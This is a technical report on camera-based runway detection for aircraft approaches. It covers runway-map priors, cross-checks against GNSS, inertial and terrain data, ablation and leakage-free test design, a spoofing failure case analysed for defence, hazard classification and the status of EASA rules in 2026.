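Local GNSS interference can also affect every aircraft at one airport, so the log should include the receiver's own quality figures. For the same reason, the system should not correct its map automatically. Otherwise, errors from a month of interference or a shared fault in the network could enter the runway record, and measurements from later flights would match them. The airline should block the runway and send the evidence to its supplier, which can ask the state for an answer.

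### When the camera and the map disagree in flight

During an approach, the software cannot wait for data from more flights. A large disagreement means that the runway data, the aircraft's position or attitude, or the network's output is wrong, and past incidents show why it is unsafe to decide in advance which to trust.

The map was wrong at Kathmandu, but in other cases the error was in the aircraft's position. Aviation Today's *Safety Perils of a Lone Positioning Source* (2004) describes an airliner that descended towards a ridge in the dark in March 2003, well off its approach path, and cleared the trees by 55 feet. The terrain warning system had no independent source of position, so it could not be relied on to reveal the error. Airbus' *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems operations based on GPS data* (2017) reports that position errors also caused false terrain alerts and unnecessary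 go-arounds. Airbus responded by feeding GPS positions directly to the warning computer.

Visual evidence from the pilots or the camera can also be misleading. Flight Safety Foundation (2006) describes a regional jet whose crew saw an airport at night, apparently took it for their destination and began descending towards it. The terrain warning database did not include that airport, so the system sounded "TERRAIN, PULL UP". The database was incomplete, but the crew was heading for the wrong airport. A rule that always trusted the camera over the map would have dismissed the warning because there was a runway below.

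Averaging the map and camera positions does not remove an error in one of them. If the map is 26 m out and the camera is right, the average is 13 m out. Giving more weight to the source with the smaller stated error does not solve this either, because a faulty source can have a small stated error.

At 70 m/s, an aircraft 556 m from the threshold reaches it in eight seconds, which leaves little time to investigate. Troubleshooting can also make things worse. ATSB's *Data entry and navigational issues involving Airbus A330-343X, 9M-XXM, Sydney Airport* found that after an A330 left Sydney in 2015 with a navigation problem, the crew's attempts to fix it further degraded the navigation, flight guidance and flight control systems.

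The rules therefore need to be simple and fixed before the flight:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Disagreement before guidance starts | Do not start guidance. Show the detected runway to the pilot, marked as unconfirmed. |
| Disagreement during guidance, and the pilot can see the runway | Withdraw guidance and show what disagrees. The pilot lands by eye or goes around. |
| Disagreement during guidance, and nobody can see the runway | Go around. |
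| No detection by the minimum height | Go around, even if GNSS and the map agree perfectly. |

The last rule would have applied at Kathmandu. Visibility was about 200 m, and no one mentioned the runway appearing until about five seconds before touchdown. A camera might have captured no more than the pilots saw, so its images would not have contradicted the map and navigation system, which agreed on the wrong place.

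Under these rules, outdated data would cause go-arounds at runways where nothing else is wrong. IATA warns that crews who hear too many false terrain alerts learn to ignore them, and some airlines tell crews to dismiss alerts in certain circumstances. The remedy is to correct or block the record after the first confirmed case rather than widen the gate until the alerts stop.

A go-around also needs a reliable position, especially among mountains. If GNSS might be causing the disagreement, the system should not simply follow a GNSS path back up. The builder has to decide beforehand which other source will guide the climb, such as inertial navigation started from a position that several sources confirmed earlier in the approach.

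## Measuring whether a map reduces dependence on the training airports

Runway data introduces failures of its own, so a builder needs to know how much it helps. It should help most at airports outside the training set, where knowing the runway's surveyed location, orientation and size should make the network less dependent on familiar surroundings. This is plausible, but it addresses only some of the ways a network can fail at a new airport.

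### What a map can and cannot compensate for

| Failure at an unfamiliar airport | What runway data can do |
|---|---|
| The network reports a road or river as a runway | A gate removes it if it lies outside the expected region |
| The network gives a parallel runway the higher score | A gate or ranking picks the right one, if the attitude is accurate enough |
| The network guesses distance from typical runway widths | The published width replaces the guess |
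| The network misses the runway | A gate cannot add a detection |
| The network misplaces a corner | A corner test may reject the frame, but cannot move the corner |

Even with a map, the network still has to recognise the runway's pixels. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. It did well on X-Plane images of airports it had not trained on, but poorly on images from four other sources. The runways looked different across the five sources but were in nearly the same places, so a map would have given nearly the same prediction for each source.

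A gate can still reduce misses indirectly, because it lets the builder lower the detector's confidence threshold. If false detections were spread evenly over the example image, the 30-pixel gate calculated earlier would remove all but one in 370 of them, and the builder could accept much fainter runways for the same number of false alarms. The real gain is probably smaller, because taxiways and other runways cluster around the intended runway.

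The corner test helps even less with accuracy. Suppose the corner errors double at an unfamiliar airport, from 1 pixel to 2, but the network still estimates them at 1. The sum of squared residuals is then four times as large on average, and a test designed for one false alarm in 1,000 rejects about 18% of frames. The other 82% pass with pose errors twice the usual size. For random noise, the size of the residual is almost unrelated to the size of the pose error, so the accepted frames are no more accurate than the rejected ones. A high rejection rate is still a useful warning about the airport.

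### An experiment to test the claim

Better results with a map do not prove that the system depends less on its training airports, because the map may help equally everywhere. The quantity to measure is the gap between familiar and unfamiliar airports:

gap = miss rate at held-out airports − miss rate at training airports

reduction in dependence = gap without the map − gap with the map

Suppose a system misses 2% of runways at its training airports and 8% at held-out airports. If a map cuts these rates to 1% and 7%, the system improves, but the gap is still six percentage points. If the map leaves the first rate at 2% and cuts the second to 4%, the gap falls to two points, and the system depends less on the training airports. The builder can calculate the same gap for false detections and pose error. The figures for training airports must come from flights kept out of training, or the network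 will be tested on images it was trained on.

An ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time, would compare these versions on the same images:

| Version | Use of runway data before the pose calculation |
|---|---|
| No map | None; the software takes the detection with the highest confidence |
| Gate only | The same network, but the software ignores detections outside the gate |
| Corner test only | The same network, but the software rejects corners that do not fit the runway's shape |
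| Map-conditioned network | A retrained network receives the predicted outline as an input |
| Blank-outline control | The map-conditioned network, with an empty outline |

Every version still needs the published runway dimensions to calculate pose, so "no map" means that the system doesn't use a map to find or check the runway. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* describes a suitable pipeline for the "no map" version.

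The blank-outline control is needed because training with maps can change how a network performs even when no map is available. Immel, Fehler and colleagues (2024) found this in *M3TR* with networks that draw road layouts from a car's sensors. Training on partly hidden maps raised the score in tests without a map from 46.5 to 47.9 out of 100. If the ordinary network were the only comparison, that gain would be wrongly attributed to the map.

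The builder should report four results for each version, by distance from the threshold:

- the share of frames in which the intended runway is in view but the system does not report it
- the number of false detections per frame, with other real runways counted separately
- the pose error, split into distance, sideways and height errors
- the share of frames that the system rejects

Pose error is the easiest of these measures to misread, because a version that rejects the hardest half of the frames will look more accurate when it is scored only on the rest. A fair comparison measures pose error only on the frames that every version accepts, and separately counts accepted frames with dangerously large errors.

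If the true pose is not known accurately, a measure from *Keyline Detection with YOLO* can help distinguish poorly placed corners from missed runways. It is the share of images in which the network places at least three corners or runway lines accurately. Three is the minimum for a solver that combines points and lines, but it does not guarantee a pose. For example, the two sidelines and the centre line are parallel on the ground, so they cannot determine the aircraft's distance from the threshold.

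Next, the builder repeats the experiment with wrong or missing map data: the whole runway shifted by 5, 26, 100 and 200 m, a width 5% too small, a parallel runway's record, and no record. The earlier calculations predict some of the results. With the 99.9% gates, a sideways shift of more than about 126 m should make the system reject the real runway in most frames at 3,704 m. At 556 m, a shift of more than about 41 m should have the same effect. If the system still accepts the real runway in most frames at much larger shifts, the test is probably faulty.

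The builder can test outdated maps without simulating them, because navigation data comes out in dated editions every 28 days. Each test flight can be paired with the editions from one, six and 24 months earlier. Most runways will not have changed, so the test should deliberately include airports where a threshold moved or a runway closed.

The number of test airports matters more than the number of test images. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* uses 683 real test images, but they come from 38 approaches to 10 airports. If a detector has no serious failures at 10 randomly chosen airports, it could still fail seriously at up to 26% of all airports, at 95% confidence. With 130 airports, about the number that Bougacha and colleagues held out, that limit falls to 2.3%. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole airports.

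### How the test can leak

Leakage means that information about the test airports reaches the system before the test. The simplest case is a random split of images, which puts pictures of the same runway in both the training and test sets. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* rejects random splits for this reason. Holding out single runways is not enough either, because a parallel runway in the training set shares their surroundings.

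Road research shows how large the effect can be. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) examined nuScenes, a public set of driving data from Boston and Singapore. About 80% of its validation samples and 85% of its test samples lay within 5 m of a training sample. When the team retrained existing methods and tested them in areas separate from the training areas, some lost more than 45 points out of 100 because the networks had partly memorised the streets.

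Leakage of this kind would make a map look less useful than it is. A network that has memorised the test airports already has their layouts stored in its weights, so giving it a map adds little. Leakage can also mislead builders about which design choices help. When Lilja and colleagues trained and tested on separate areas, they found that some choices, such as training the network to estimate depth as well, mattered less than earlier studies had suggested.

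Tuning the map prior on the test airports gives the gated version an unfair advantage over the no-map version. This happens, for example, if the builder tries ten gate sizes and reports the one that works best on those airports. The builder should choose gate sizes, confidence thresholds and rejection limits using a third group of airports, and keep them fixed during the test.

Labels can also leak if the builder makes both the labels and the map prior by projecting the same database from the same aircraft pose. A map-conditioned network can then copy its input, as described earlier, and a gate never rejects a correct detection. Errors in the database also go unnoticed. If the database puts the runway 5 m too far to one side, a network that copies it has no measured error, while one that finds the real edges appears to be off by 1.2 pixels at 3,704 m.

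Avoiding this requires labels from a source other than the map under test, such as hand marking or a separate survey. With LARD 2.0, a builder could take the labels from the corrected runway corners and the map prior from the original open database, which has real errors of several metres. The aircraft poses in LARD 2.0 are exact, so the builder would also have to add realistic attitude and position errors before projecting the prior.

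### Published results for runways

No published study appears to have made this comparison for runways. The closest ones test networks at held-out airports but give them no map.

Bougacha and colleagues provide a baseline from a YOLO detector trained on about half of LARD 2.0's airports and tested on the rest. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 here and is higher when a detector finds more of the right objects with fewer false reports. The detector scored 96.7 when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 50% (shared area divided by combined area), 81.2 when it had to overlap by at least 75%, and 69.7 averaged over a range of thresholds.

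In these images, then, the detector usually found the runway but had more trouble placing the box precisely. A gate could therefore do little to reduce misses and could not make the boxes more precise, but it might remove false detections. The detector reported 80,002 boxes for 61,788 labelled runways, so at least 18,000 were duplicates, false detections or runways outside the labelled range. Many of these may have had low confidence scores.

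These are synthetic images in clear daylight, and a map may help more in haze or at night. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* covers such conditions and uses 6,730 real training images from 95 airports. Its images range from 6 km before the threshold to 1 km past it, and its test airports are separate from those used for training and validation. Adding a gate would be a fairly small extension of either study. The researchers would also need unused flights to the training airports to measure the gap.

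### Evidence from road driving

Several teams have given map priors to networks that draw lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around a car. They score the drawings by mean average precision (mAP), typically counting a line as correct if its distance from the true one is within a threshold of 0.5 to 2 m.

The cleanest comparison comes from Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NavMapFusion*. They gave a network road lines from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit, and tested it on areas of nuScenes separate from the training areas. They trained it for several sizes of area around the car:

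| Length of the area | Score without a map | Score with a map | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35.6 | 35.6 | None |
| 80 m | 20.9 | 21.9 | 5% |
| 100 m | 22.4 | 26.6 | 19% |
| 120 m | 11.8 | 18.0 | 53% |
| 150 m | 6.1 | 9.6 | 57% |

The map helped most where the cameras had a poor view, and it didn't help at all where their view was good. Even with a map, the score at 150 m was far below the score at 60 m without one.

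A more detailed prior seems to help at short range too. *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used satellite pictures, again on separate areas. At 60 m, its two versions scored 47.3 and 54.9, compared with 40.3 for a camera-only system. Another team designed the camera-only system, so the satellite pictures may not account for the whole difference.

Wrong maps can cancel these gains. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-PrevPredMap*, shifted whole maps sideways or lengthwise, and Monninger and colleagues supplied maps from other places. Scores in the next table are comparable only within a row:

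| Test | No map | Correct map | Wrong map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monninger, map from another place | 22.4 | 26.6 | 17.8 |
| The same, after training with 10% wrong maps | 22.4 | 24.7 | 24.0 |
| Peng, whole map shifted by up to 3 m | 74.0 | 85.6 | 77.0 |
| Peng, whole map shifted by up to 9 m | 74.0 | 85.6 | 74.6 |

In the first row, a plausible map of the wrong place gave worse results than no map. Training with some wrong maps removed most of that harm, but also lost nearly half of the gain from a correct map. Monninger and colleagues take the 24.0 as a sign of fault tolerance. It is also a little suspicious, because a map of somewhere else should not beat no map. The training itself probably improved the network, in which case the content of the correct map added only about 0.7 points.

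Peng and colleagues found that shifting the map by up to 3 m removed about three quarters of its benefit. Moving individual lines by the same amount did much less harm (the score was 81.9), but the network had been trained on errors of that kind. The study also appears to use the original nuScenes split, in which the training and evaluation areas overlap, so it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar places.

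Simulated errors are an imperfect substitute for real ones. *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models* (Bateman, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested networks against several years of real road changes recorded by the delivery-robot company Nuro, and found that networks trained on simulated errors still coped substantially worse with real changes. *ArgoTweak* (2025) attributes this to real changes affecting related elements together. Training on its hand-made set of realistic outdated maps narrowed the difference.

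### What carries over to runways

The pattern with distance in the road studies probably applies to runways too. A map should help most early in the approach, when a runway 11 pixels wide shows little detail. The sizes of the gains are not transferable, because drawing a street layout is a very different task from finding one rectangle several kilometres away. The road studies also feed the map into the network, so they provide no direct evidence about a gate or a corner test.

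Tolerance to map errors has to be converted into pixels. A 3 m shift is larger than the road studies' scoring tolerance, but it moves the example runway by only 0.7 pixels at 3,704 m and 4.8 pixels at 556 m. A map-conditioned network should therefore tolerate the shift at the longer distance, but may not at the shorter one. The result for maps of the wrong place is more worrying, because a system could plausibly use a parallel runway's record by mistake.

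Copying from the map is a greater risk with runways than with roads, because a runway outline already gives the network everything it has to find. OpenStreetMap's road lines leave out the lane dividers, so the network has to find those in the images. Immel and colleagues observed that networks quickly learn to copy map elements to their output, and scored only the elements missing from the map. A runway test has no missing elements to score, so it has to use wrong outlines and blank images.

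Kim and colleagues ran the blank-picture test for another purpose. With all six cameras blanked, their two versions still scored 40.1 and 32.9, and the first kept 85% of its normal score. This is a useful backup for a car that has lost its cameras. But a landing system that reports a runway from a black picture is only reproducing what is in its database, so every such report should count as a false detection.

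Monninger and colleagues blanked the camera data in 30% of training cases to make their network use the map more, which raised its score from 26.6 to 27.2. Someone training a runway detector should blank the map's runway outline more often than the camera image, and should label any example with a blank image "no runway".

Their network also left out a side road that was visible to the cameras but missing from the map. When they removed more than 70% of the map's lines, the network did worse than one with no map. A runway network could similarly miss a newly opened runway if its database predates the runway.

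### How dependence moves to the database

Peng and colleagues measured how much a network depends on having a map after being trained with one. A version trained only with maps scored 82.9 with a map and 16.6 without. Another version, trained without a map in half of its cases, scored 80.9 and 74.0. If overall performance is roughly the average over all locations, the first version does better only when maps cover at least about 97% of them.

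Runway data may not reach that level for small airfields. The avionics maker Garmin (2026) warns pilots in a July manual that its database lacks runway end positions for some airports, so its synthetic vision display does not draw those runways. The manual does not give the number of airports affected. As with mapping databases, there appear to be no public coverage figures for runway ends by country or airport size.

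A builder comparing a supplier's list with the planned destinations should therefore record, for each destination, whether the supplier has both runway ends, a width, threshold elevations and a full outline, and how accurate each value is. Grouping the results by country and runway length will show where the system would have to work without a map or with a poor one.

An airport's map record also has to be precise and up to date. The Kathmandu threshold had coordinates in whole arc-seconds, and the warning about Bangoka's displaced threshold came two years after the change. A system that depends on maps would perform worse at such airports even if its network had trained on thousands of images of them.

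The network may perform worst at the same airports where the map data is poor. Bougacha and colleagues began with the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 because the satellite images were poor. They also removed runways without the standard threshold stripes. A map ablation on the remaining 260 airports would test well-marked runways at large airports, where surveys are probably good too. Both the network and the map could fail on a short runway with worn paint and an old survey, and an average over large airports would not show this.

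Results should therefore be reported separately by airport size, region, data source and age of the last survey. If the map helps at large airports but not at small ones, the builder can restrict the system to runways with verified data or collect more training images from small airfields. The no-map version should be tested separately at airports with no map record, and the test should count false detections, since there is no gate to remove them.

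## Cross-checking against other navigation and assessing the safety of the whole

Many faults that pass both the gate and the corner test leave a runway of the right shape in roughly the right part of the image. To find them, the system needs a measurement of the aircraft's position that does not come from the camera. This can come from GNSS, inertial sensors or a radio altimeter, which times radio echoes to measure the height above the ground directly below.

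### Comparing the camera with GNSS

*Computer Vision Systems and Methods for Aiding Landing Decision* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022), a Honeywell patent application, describes a system that advises pilots whether to continue a landing or go around. The system finds at least three points on the runway in the image, looks up the runway's position in the navigation database, and calculates the aircraft's latitude, longitude and altitude. It can then compare this position with the GPS position. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the system warns the pilot and stops giving advice based on the camera.

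The claims do not give a value for the threshold. A builder can calculate one from the expected errors:

difference = camera position − GNSS position

spread² = camera error² + GNSS error² + map error²

alarm threshold = k × spread

The errors here are standard deviations, and the formula assumes they are independent. The sum includes the map error because the software needs the runway's coordinates to compare the two positions. A k of 3.29 gives one false alarm in 1,000 tests.

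An error just above the threshold triggers the alarm only about half the time, because noise can hide part of it. For the alarm to catch an error 99.9% of the time, the error has to be about 6.4 times the spread.

The next table applies this to sideways position in the example camera. It assumes corner errors of 1 pixel, an attitude from inertial sensors accurate to 0.1°, and runway coordinates accurate to 0.5 m. The 10 m receiver is ordinary GPS with the accuracy Daedalean assumed, and the 1.5 m receiver uses satellite corrections.

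| | 3,704 m from the threshold | 556 m from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Camera error | 8 m | 1.2 m |
| Alarm threshold with a 10 m receiver | 42 m | 33 m |
| Error caught 99.9% of the time | 82 m | 64 m |
| Alarm threshold with a 1.5 m receiver | 27 m | 6.5 m |
| Error caught 99.9% of the time | 53 m | 13 m |

With the 10 m receiver, the comparison cannot reliably catch an error as large as the 40 m horizontal alert limit for a Category I approach. The better receiver can, but only at short range. At 556 m, the 26 m error at Kathmandu would almost certainly trigger an alarm with the better receiver, but in only about one test in four with the 10 m receiver.

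The comparison is weaker along the approach. If the runway width is 5% too small, a four-corner fit with a known attitude places the aircraft 26 m too close at 556 m. The alarm threshold for distance at that point is about 38 m even with the better receiver, so most single tests would miss the error. Daedalean's engineers found their wrong width by comparing the camera with GPS, but they did so after the flight, using data from a whole approach.

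If the camera error in the formula comes from the network's own estimate, a poor image also raises the alarm threshold, so the comparison tolerates the largest differences when the camera is at its worst. The builder should set a maximum threshold and treat the comparison as unavailable when the calculated threshold exceeds it.

### Inertial sensors and the radio altimeter

Inertial position drifts, so it is more useful for checking how far the aircraft has moved than where it is. Suppose the aircraft's distance from the threshold falls from 1,852 m to 556 m, a change of 1,296 m, in about 19 seconds. If the inertial speed is wrong by 0.5 m/s, the inertial distance is wrong by about 9 m. A camera system that takes its scale from a runway width 5% too small would measure 1,231 m, 65 m short.

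This test does not use the runway's coordinates or GNSS, so it is one of the few ways to check the published width in flight. But it needs precise corner positions. With corner errors of 1 pixel, the camera's distance error at 1,852 m is about 120 m, which hides the shortfall. With errors of 0.2 pixels, the distance error is 24 m, and averaging a few frames would reveal the shortfall. Chen and colleagues include an optional comparison of speed as well as position, which would work the same way.

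Inertial data can also expose a sudden jump in the GNSS position, because the aircraft cannot move 200 m sideways in a second. A spoofer who shifts the position by 0.5 m/s is harder to catch, because the position is 30 m out after a minute and an inertial unit with a speed error of 0.5 m/s could have drifted as far.

The radio altimeter measures height above the ground, which is not the same as height above the runway until the aircraft is over it. Before then, the software needs a terrain model:

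height above threshold = radio height + ground elevation below the aircraft − threshold elevation

If the altimeter is accurate to 2% and the terrain model meets ICAO's requirement for the area around an airport, the alarm threshold for the camera's height is about 66 m at a range of 3,704 m and 9 m at 556 m. The camera causes most of the spread at long range. GNSS height is much more accurate there, and its alarm threshold against the altimeter is about 17 m, so forgetting to correct for a geoid undulation of 45 m would easily trigger the alarm.

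### Landing without GNSS

A camera system is most valuable when GNSS has failed, but it cannot then be checked against GNSS. *A hybrid navigation control solution for autonomous approach and landing* (Oman Lundin, Kraiem and colleagues, 2026), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, combines GNSS, inertial sensors, vision, air data and distance measuring equipment (DME), which measures the range to a radio beacon on the ground.

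The team built two versions of the filter that combines the measurements. The loosely coupled version takes the position and velocity calculated by the GNSS receiver. The tightly coupled version takes the raw satellite measurements, so it can generally still use three satellites when the receiver alone needs four. A separate filter estimates the bias in each DME measurement. The team tested the filters on real flight data with simulated permanent and intermittent GNSS outages. They also added a DME error model to an earlier control method that steers by the pose calculated from the image, and ran it from cruise to landing on a real-time simulation platform.

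The team reports that its results show robust navigation is feasible with such hybrid designs. The conference abstract gives no position errors, so it does not show how tight an alarm threshold the remaining sensors could support. DME ranges are typically accurate to only a tenth or two of a nautical mile, so they could reveal a position error of a kilometre but not a 26 m error in a runway record.

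Combining the sensors also makes the camera harder to check. Once the filter includes the camera's measurements, its output depends partly on them, so comparing the camera with that output makes the camera look more accurate than it is. The builder can avoid this by comparing the camera with a second filter that doesn't use it. GNSS engineers use a version of this method called solution separation, in which they run an extra filter for each measurement, leaving that measurement out.

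### Checking the terrain model

Researchers on synthetic vision faced a similar question about trusting a stored map. A wrong terrain database could show a pilot a valley where there is a hill. Their integrity monitors compare the ground that the aircraft measures with the ground in the database:

disagreement = GNSS height above sea level − radio height − ground elevation in the database

The software combines these values along the flight path into the same kind of sum of squares as in the corner test. With 50 measurements, one per second, and an expected error σ of 4 m, the sum should be about 50 if the errors are independent, and it should exceed 87 only once in 1,000 tests. A terrain model that is 5 m too high everywhere would nearly always trigger the alarm, while one that is 3 m too high would trigger it about a quarter of the time.

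The errors are not independent, because a GNSS height error lasts much longer than a second. The researchers therefore also tested the change from each disagreement to the next, which cancels any constant offset. This test can detect hills in the wrong place, but not a model that is too high everywhere.

Hills also let the monitor detect a wrong horizontal position. If the ground slopes by 10% across the flight path, a GNSS error of 200 m to one side changes the expected elevation by 20 m, which is easy to detect. A 26 m error changes it by only 2.6 m. Over flat ground, neither error changes the expected elevation, so the monitor would be of little use against spoofing in coastal Florida. Experimental systems with a laser scanner and a terrain model with points about 1 m apart can find position to within about a metre, but ICAO requires points only every 30 m or so around most airports.

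A terrain monitor checks only the elevation in the runway record, and only roughly. It can raise false alarms over woodland if its database stores bare-earth heights and the altimeter picks up the treetops.

### When two checks share one source

Two checks provide much less protection if the same error can defeat both. A standard approximation in reliability engineering shows by how much:

probability that both fail ≈ p² + βp

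Here p is the probability that one source fails and β is the fraction of failures that affect both. If p is 1 in 100,000 and the sources are independent, both fail once in 10 billion approaches. If 1% of failures are shared, both fail once in 10 million. Shared failures are then a thousand times as frequent as independent failures that happen to coincide, so reducing them matters far more than improving either source.

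GNSS is the most obvious shared source. Suppose it both sets the gate and provides the reference position. With the 10 m receiver and 0.1° attitude from the table, a 99.9% gate at 556 m extends 37 m to each side, and the alarm threshold is 33 m. If spoofing shifts the position by 35 m, the system probably still accepts the runway and raises an alarm. If the shift is 100 m, the gate excludes the true runway, so there is no camera position to compare and no alarm sounds. The software should therefore compare GNSS with the whole-image detector and treat a detection rejected by the gate as a disagreement.

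A parallel runway makes spoofing more dangerous. Suppose an aircraft is cleared to land on the right-hand of two identical runways 200 m apart. A spoofer shifts the GNSS position 200 m to the right, and the autopilot corrects by flying 200 m to the left. The left runway then appears where the right one should. Its corners fit the right runway's record, and the camera position calculated from that record matches the false GNSS position. The aircraft lands on the wrong runway without any of these checks raising an alarm.

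The remaining clue is the other runway, which is to the left of the intended one on the map but to the right of it in the camera image. A builder could use this by predicting where every runway at the airport should appear and checking the whole arrangement against the image.

The runway record is the other main shared source. A wrong entry can affect both camera and GNSS guidance, but the two errors do not always match:

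| Wrong entry | Camera position relative to the runway | GNSS position relative to the runway | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole runway 26 m to one side | Correct | 26 m wrong | A 26 m difference |
| Width 5% too small | Too close and too low | Correct | A difference that is usually lost in noise |
| Threshold since moved along the runway | Measured from the old threshold | Measured from the old threshold | Nothing |
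| Closed runway with a new one beside it | Relative to the closed runway | Relative to the closed runway | Nothing |

The first row assumes that the network measures the runway's position instead of copying a predicted outline, and the third row assumes that the network mistakes the end of the old pavement for the threshold.

A shared entry can also make a correct source look wrong. Suppose the database gives the airport's elevation for a threshold that is really 30 m lower. The GNSS and radio altimeter heights above the threshold will then both be 30 m too low, since each calculation subtracts the same wrong elevation. Software that takes a majority vote would reject the camera's correct height because the other two agree.

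Extra cameras do not necessarily help. In the three-camera system that Paul and colleagues studied, each camera feeds a neural network, and the flight management system announces a failure when all three outputs disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. This rule does not catch errors when all three outputs agree on a wrong answer. Darkness could cause such errors because it affects all three cameras at once, and the network they considered had a squared-error score of 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in other conditions.

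### Which check catches which fault

The table below summarizes the checks. "Terrain comparison" means comparing GNSS height and radio altimeter readings with the terrain model. The gate has a 30-pixel radius at 3,704 m, and the GNSS comparison uses detections from the whole image.

| Fault | Gate | Corner test | GNSS comparison | Terrain comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network reports a distant road or river | Yes | If the shape is wrong | Usually | No |
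| Network misplaces one corner | No | If the error is large compared with σ | If the position error is large enough | No |
| Network chooses a parallel runway 200 m away | Usually | If the shapes differ enough | Yes | No |
| Map puts the runway 26 m to one side | No | No | Close in, with a good receiver | No |
| Map width is 5% too small | No | No | Rarely in one test | No |
| Map has an old threshold, and the network finds the old pavement end | No | No | No | No |
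| GNSS position is 200 m to one side | No, and it rejects the true runway | No | Yes, unless a parallel runway is in the expected place | Over sloping ground |
| GNSS height is 45 m too high | No | No | Close in | Yes |
| Heading from inertial sensors is wrong by 1° | No | If the fit uses that heading | Usually | No |
| Crew or flight plan selects the wrong runway | No | No | No | No |

In the two rows with no "yes", the system is correctly following wrong inputs, and no navigation sensor can show that they are wrong. Data checks and notices have to catch an old threshold before the flight. To catch a wrong runway selection, the system can show the pilot the chosen runway in the picture and ask for confirmation, as Daedalean planned for its pilot-assistance version.

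Reading the number painted on the runway automatically would be a poor alternative, because the number is still too small in the image when the aircraft is close to the runway. In the United States these numbers are 18 m long, which at the threshold is only about 2 pixels tall in the example camera from 556 m. A camera with four times the resolution would give 9 pixels, which is still barely readable, and from that distance there are only eight seconds to act on the answer.

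### The hazard analysis in the Daedalean report

How many of these gaps are tolerable depends on the consequences of an undetected fault. Balduzzi and colleagues classified the failures of the Visual Landing System both when it advises a pilot flying in daylight and good visibility and when the aircraft lands itself.

| Failure | Advising a pilot | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Runway detection lost | Minor | Minor |
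| Guidance lost, and the system reports it | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost, and the system does not report it | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, and the system detects it | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong, and nothing detects it | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |
| False alerts from the monitor | Minor | Minor |

Undetected wrong guidance is rated only major in the first use because the pilot is expected to see the runway, notice the error and correct the path. In fog, the pilot could not do this until the last few seconds, so the rating would no longer be justified. In full autonomy, the aircraft could fly into the ground, and the engineers state that this case requires an independent monitoring or cross-check function. They included full autonomy as an example, outside the main scope of their study.

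For airliners, the usual limits are one major failure in 100,000 flight hours, one hazardous failure in 10 million and one catastrophic failure in a billion. Small aircraft have looser limits. The older ICAO rules allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance of undetected corruption in essential data, which includes runway width. The ICAO figure is not directly comparable with the failure limits, because it applies to a data value rather than an hour of flight. Even so, a wrong width affects every approach to that runway, and it is hard to see how a system could meet the catastrophic limit if its only protection against such an error were the data supplier's process.

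Balduzzi and colleagues also drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. For undetected wrong guidance to a pilot, the causes include:

- incorrect runway dimensions from the database
- locking onto the wrong runway
- locking onto an object that is not a runway
- the crew selecting the wrong runway
- extrapolating the aircraft's pose because the network has stopped finding the runway

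The first of these had happened at Vero Beach. The tree combines wrong guidance with a loss of the function that should report it. It omits an important case, in which the monitor works but uses the same wrong width as the guidance. A fault tree for a map-based system should have a separate branch for errors the monitor cannot detect, with every shared input listed under it.

The assurance levels, which run from A (the strictest) to E, have a similar gap. For full autonomy, the engineers gave guidance and monitoring level A but runway detection only level D, because they considered the loss of detection minor. Their table for full autonomy omits false detection, although their fault tree includes locking onto the wrong runway as a cause of wrong guidance. If detection stays at level D, something at level A has to confirm that the system has the right runway.

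Paul and colleagues were stricter about human supervision, assuming that a failure of their system could be catastrophic even when a pilot can override it. Their aircraft is already on the runway at speed, so the pilot has little time to take over. A pilot has similarly little time in the last seconds of an approach. They also concluded that a network may give a wrong answer to an ordinary image unlike those it trained on, and that the component receiving the answer may have to detect the error.

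### Rules and guidance in 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the furthest along in writing rules for machine learning in aircraft, but its rules are not final. It divides AI applications into three levels. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works with one, and Level 3 covers advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or absent. A display that advises a pilot would probably be Level 1, and an aircraft that lands with nobody supervising would be Level 3.

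| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for systems that assist or cooperate with people | Comments closed in March 2026; awaiting EASA's responses in September |
| EASA's second rule proposal | Requirements for individual areas of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, issue 02 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Published |
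| EASA concept paper, issue 03 | Adds Level 3 and more AI techniques | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | How to develop and assure equipment that uses machine learning | Draft |

Ryan (2026) reports the status of the two rule proposals in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA wrote the first proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA (2026) describes issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap, but the 283-page issue 02 remains the more developed guidance. The first proposal does not cover Level 3, so the rules are least settled for full autonomy, where undetected wrong guidance would be catastrophic.

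ED-324 and ARP6983 are the European and American numbers for the same standard, which EUROCAE is writing with SAE International, an engineering standards body. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, while a EUROCAE working group page gave a target of 31 December 2026. It does not appear to have been published yet, and until it is, a builder has to agree on a method with the certifying authority for each project.

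The two FAA-sponsored studies are research and do not set FAA policy. According to Paul and colleagues, the FAA and NASA are considering an approach called Overarching Properties for software that existing standards cannot cover. An applicant would have to show that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the product implements it correctly, and that anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm.

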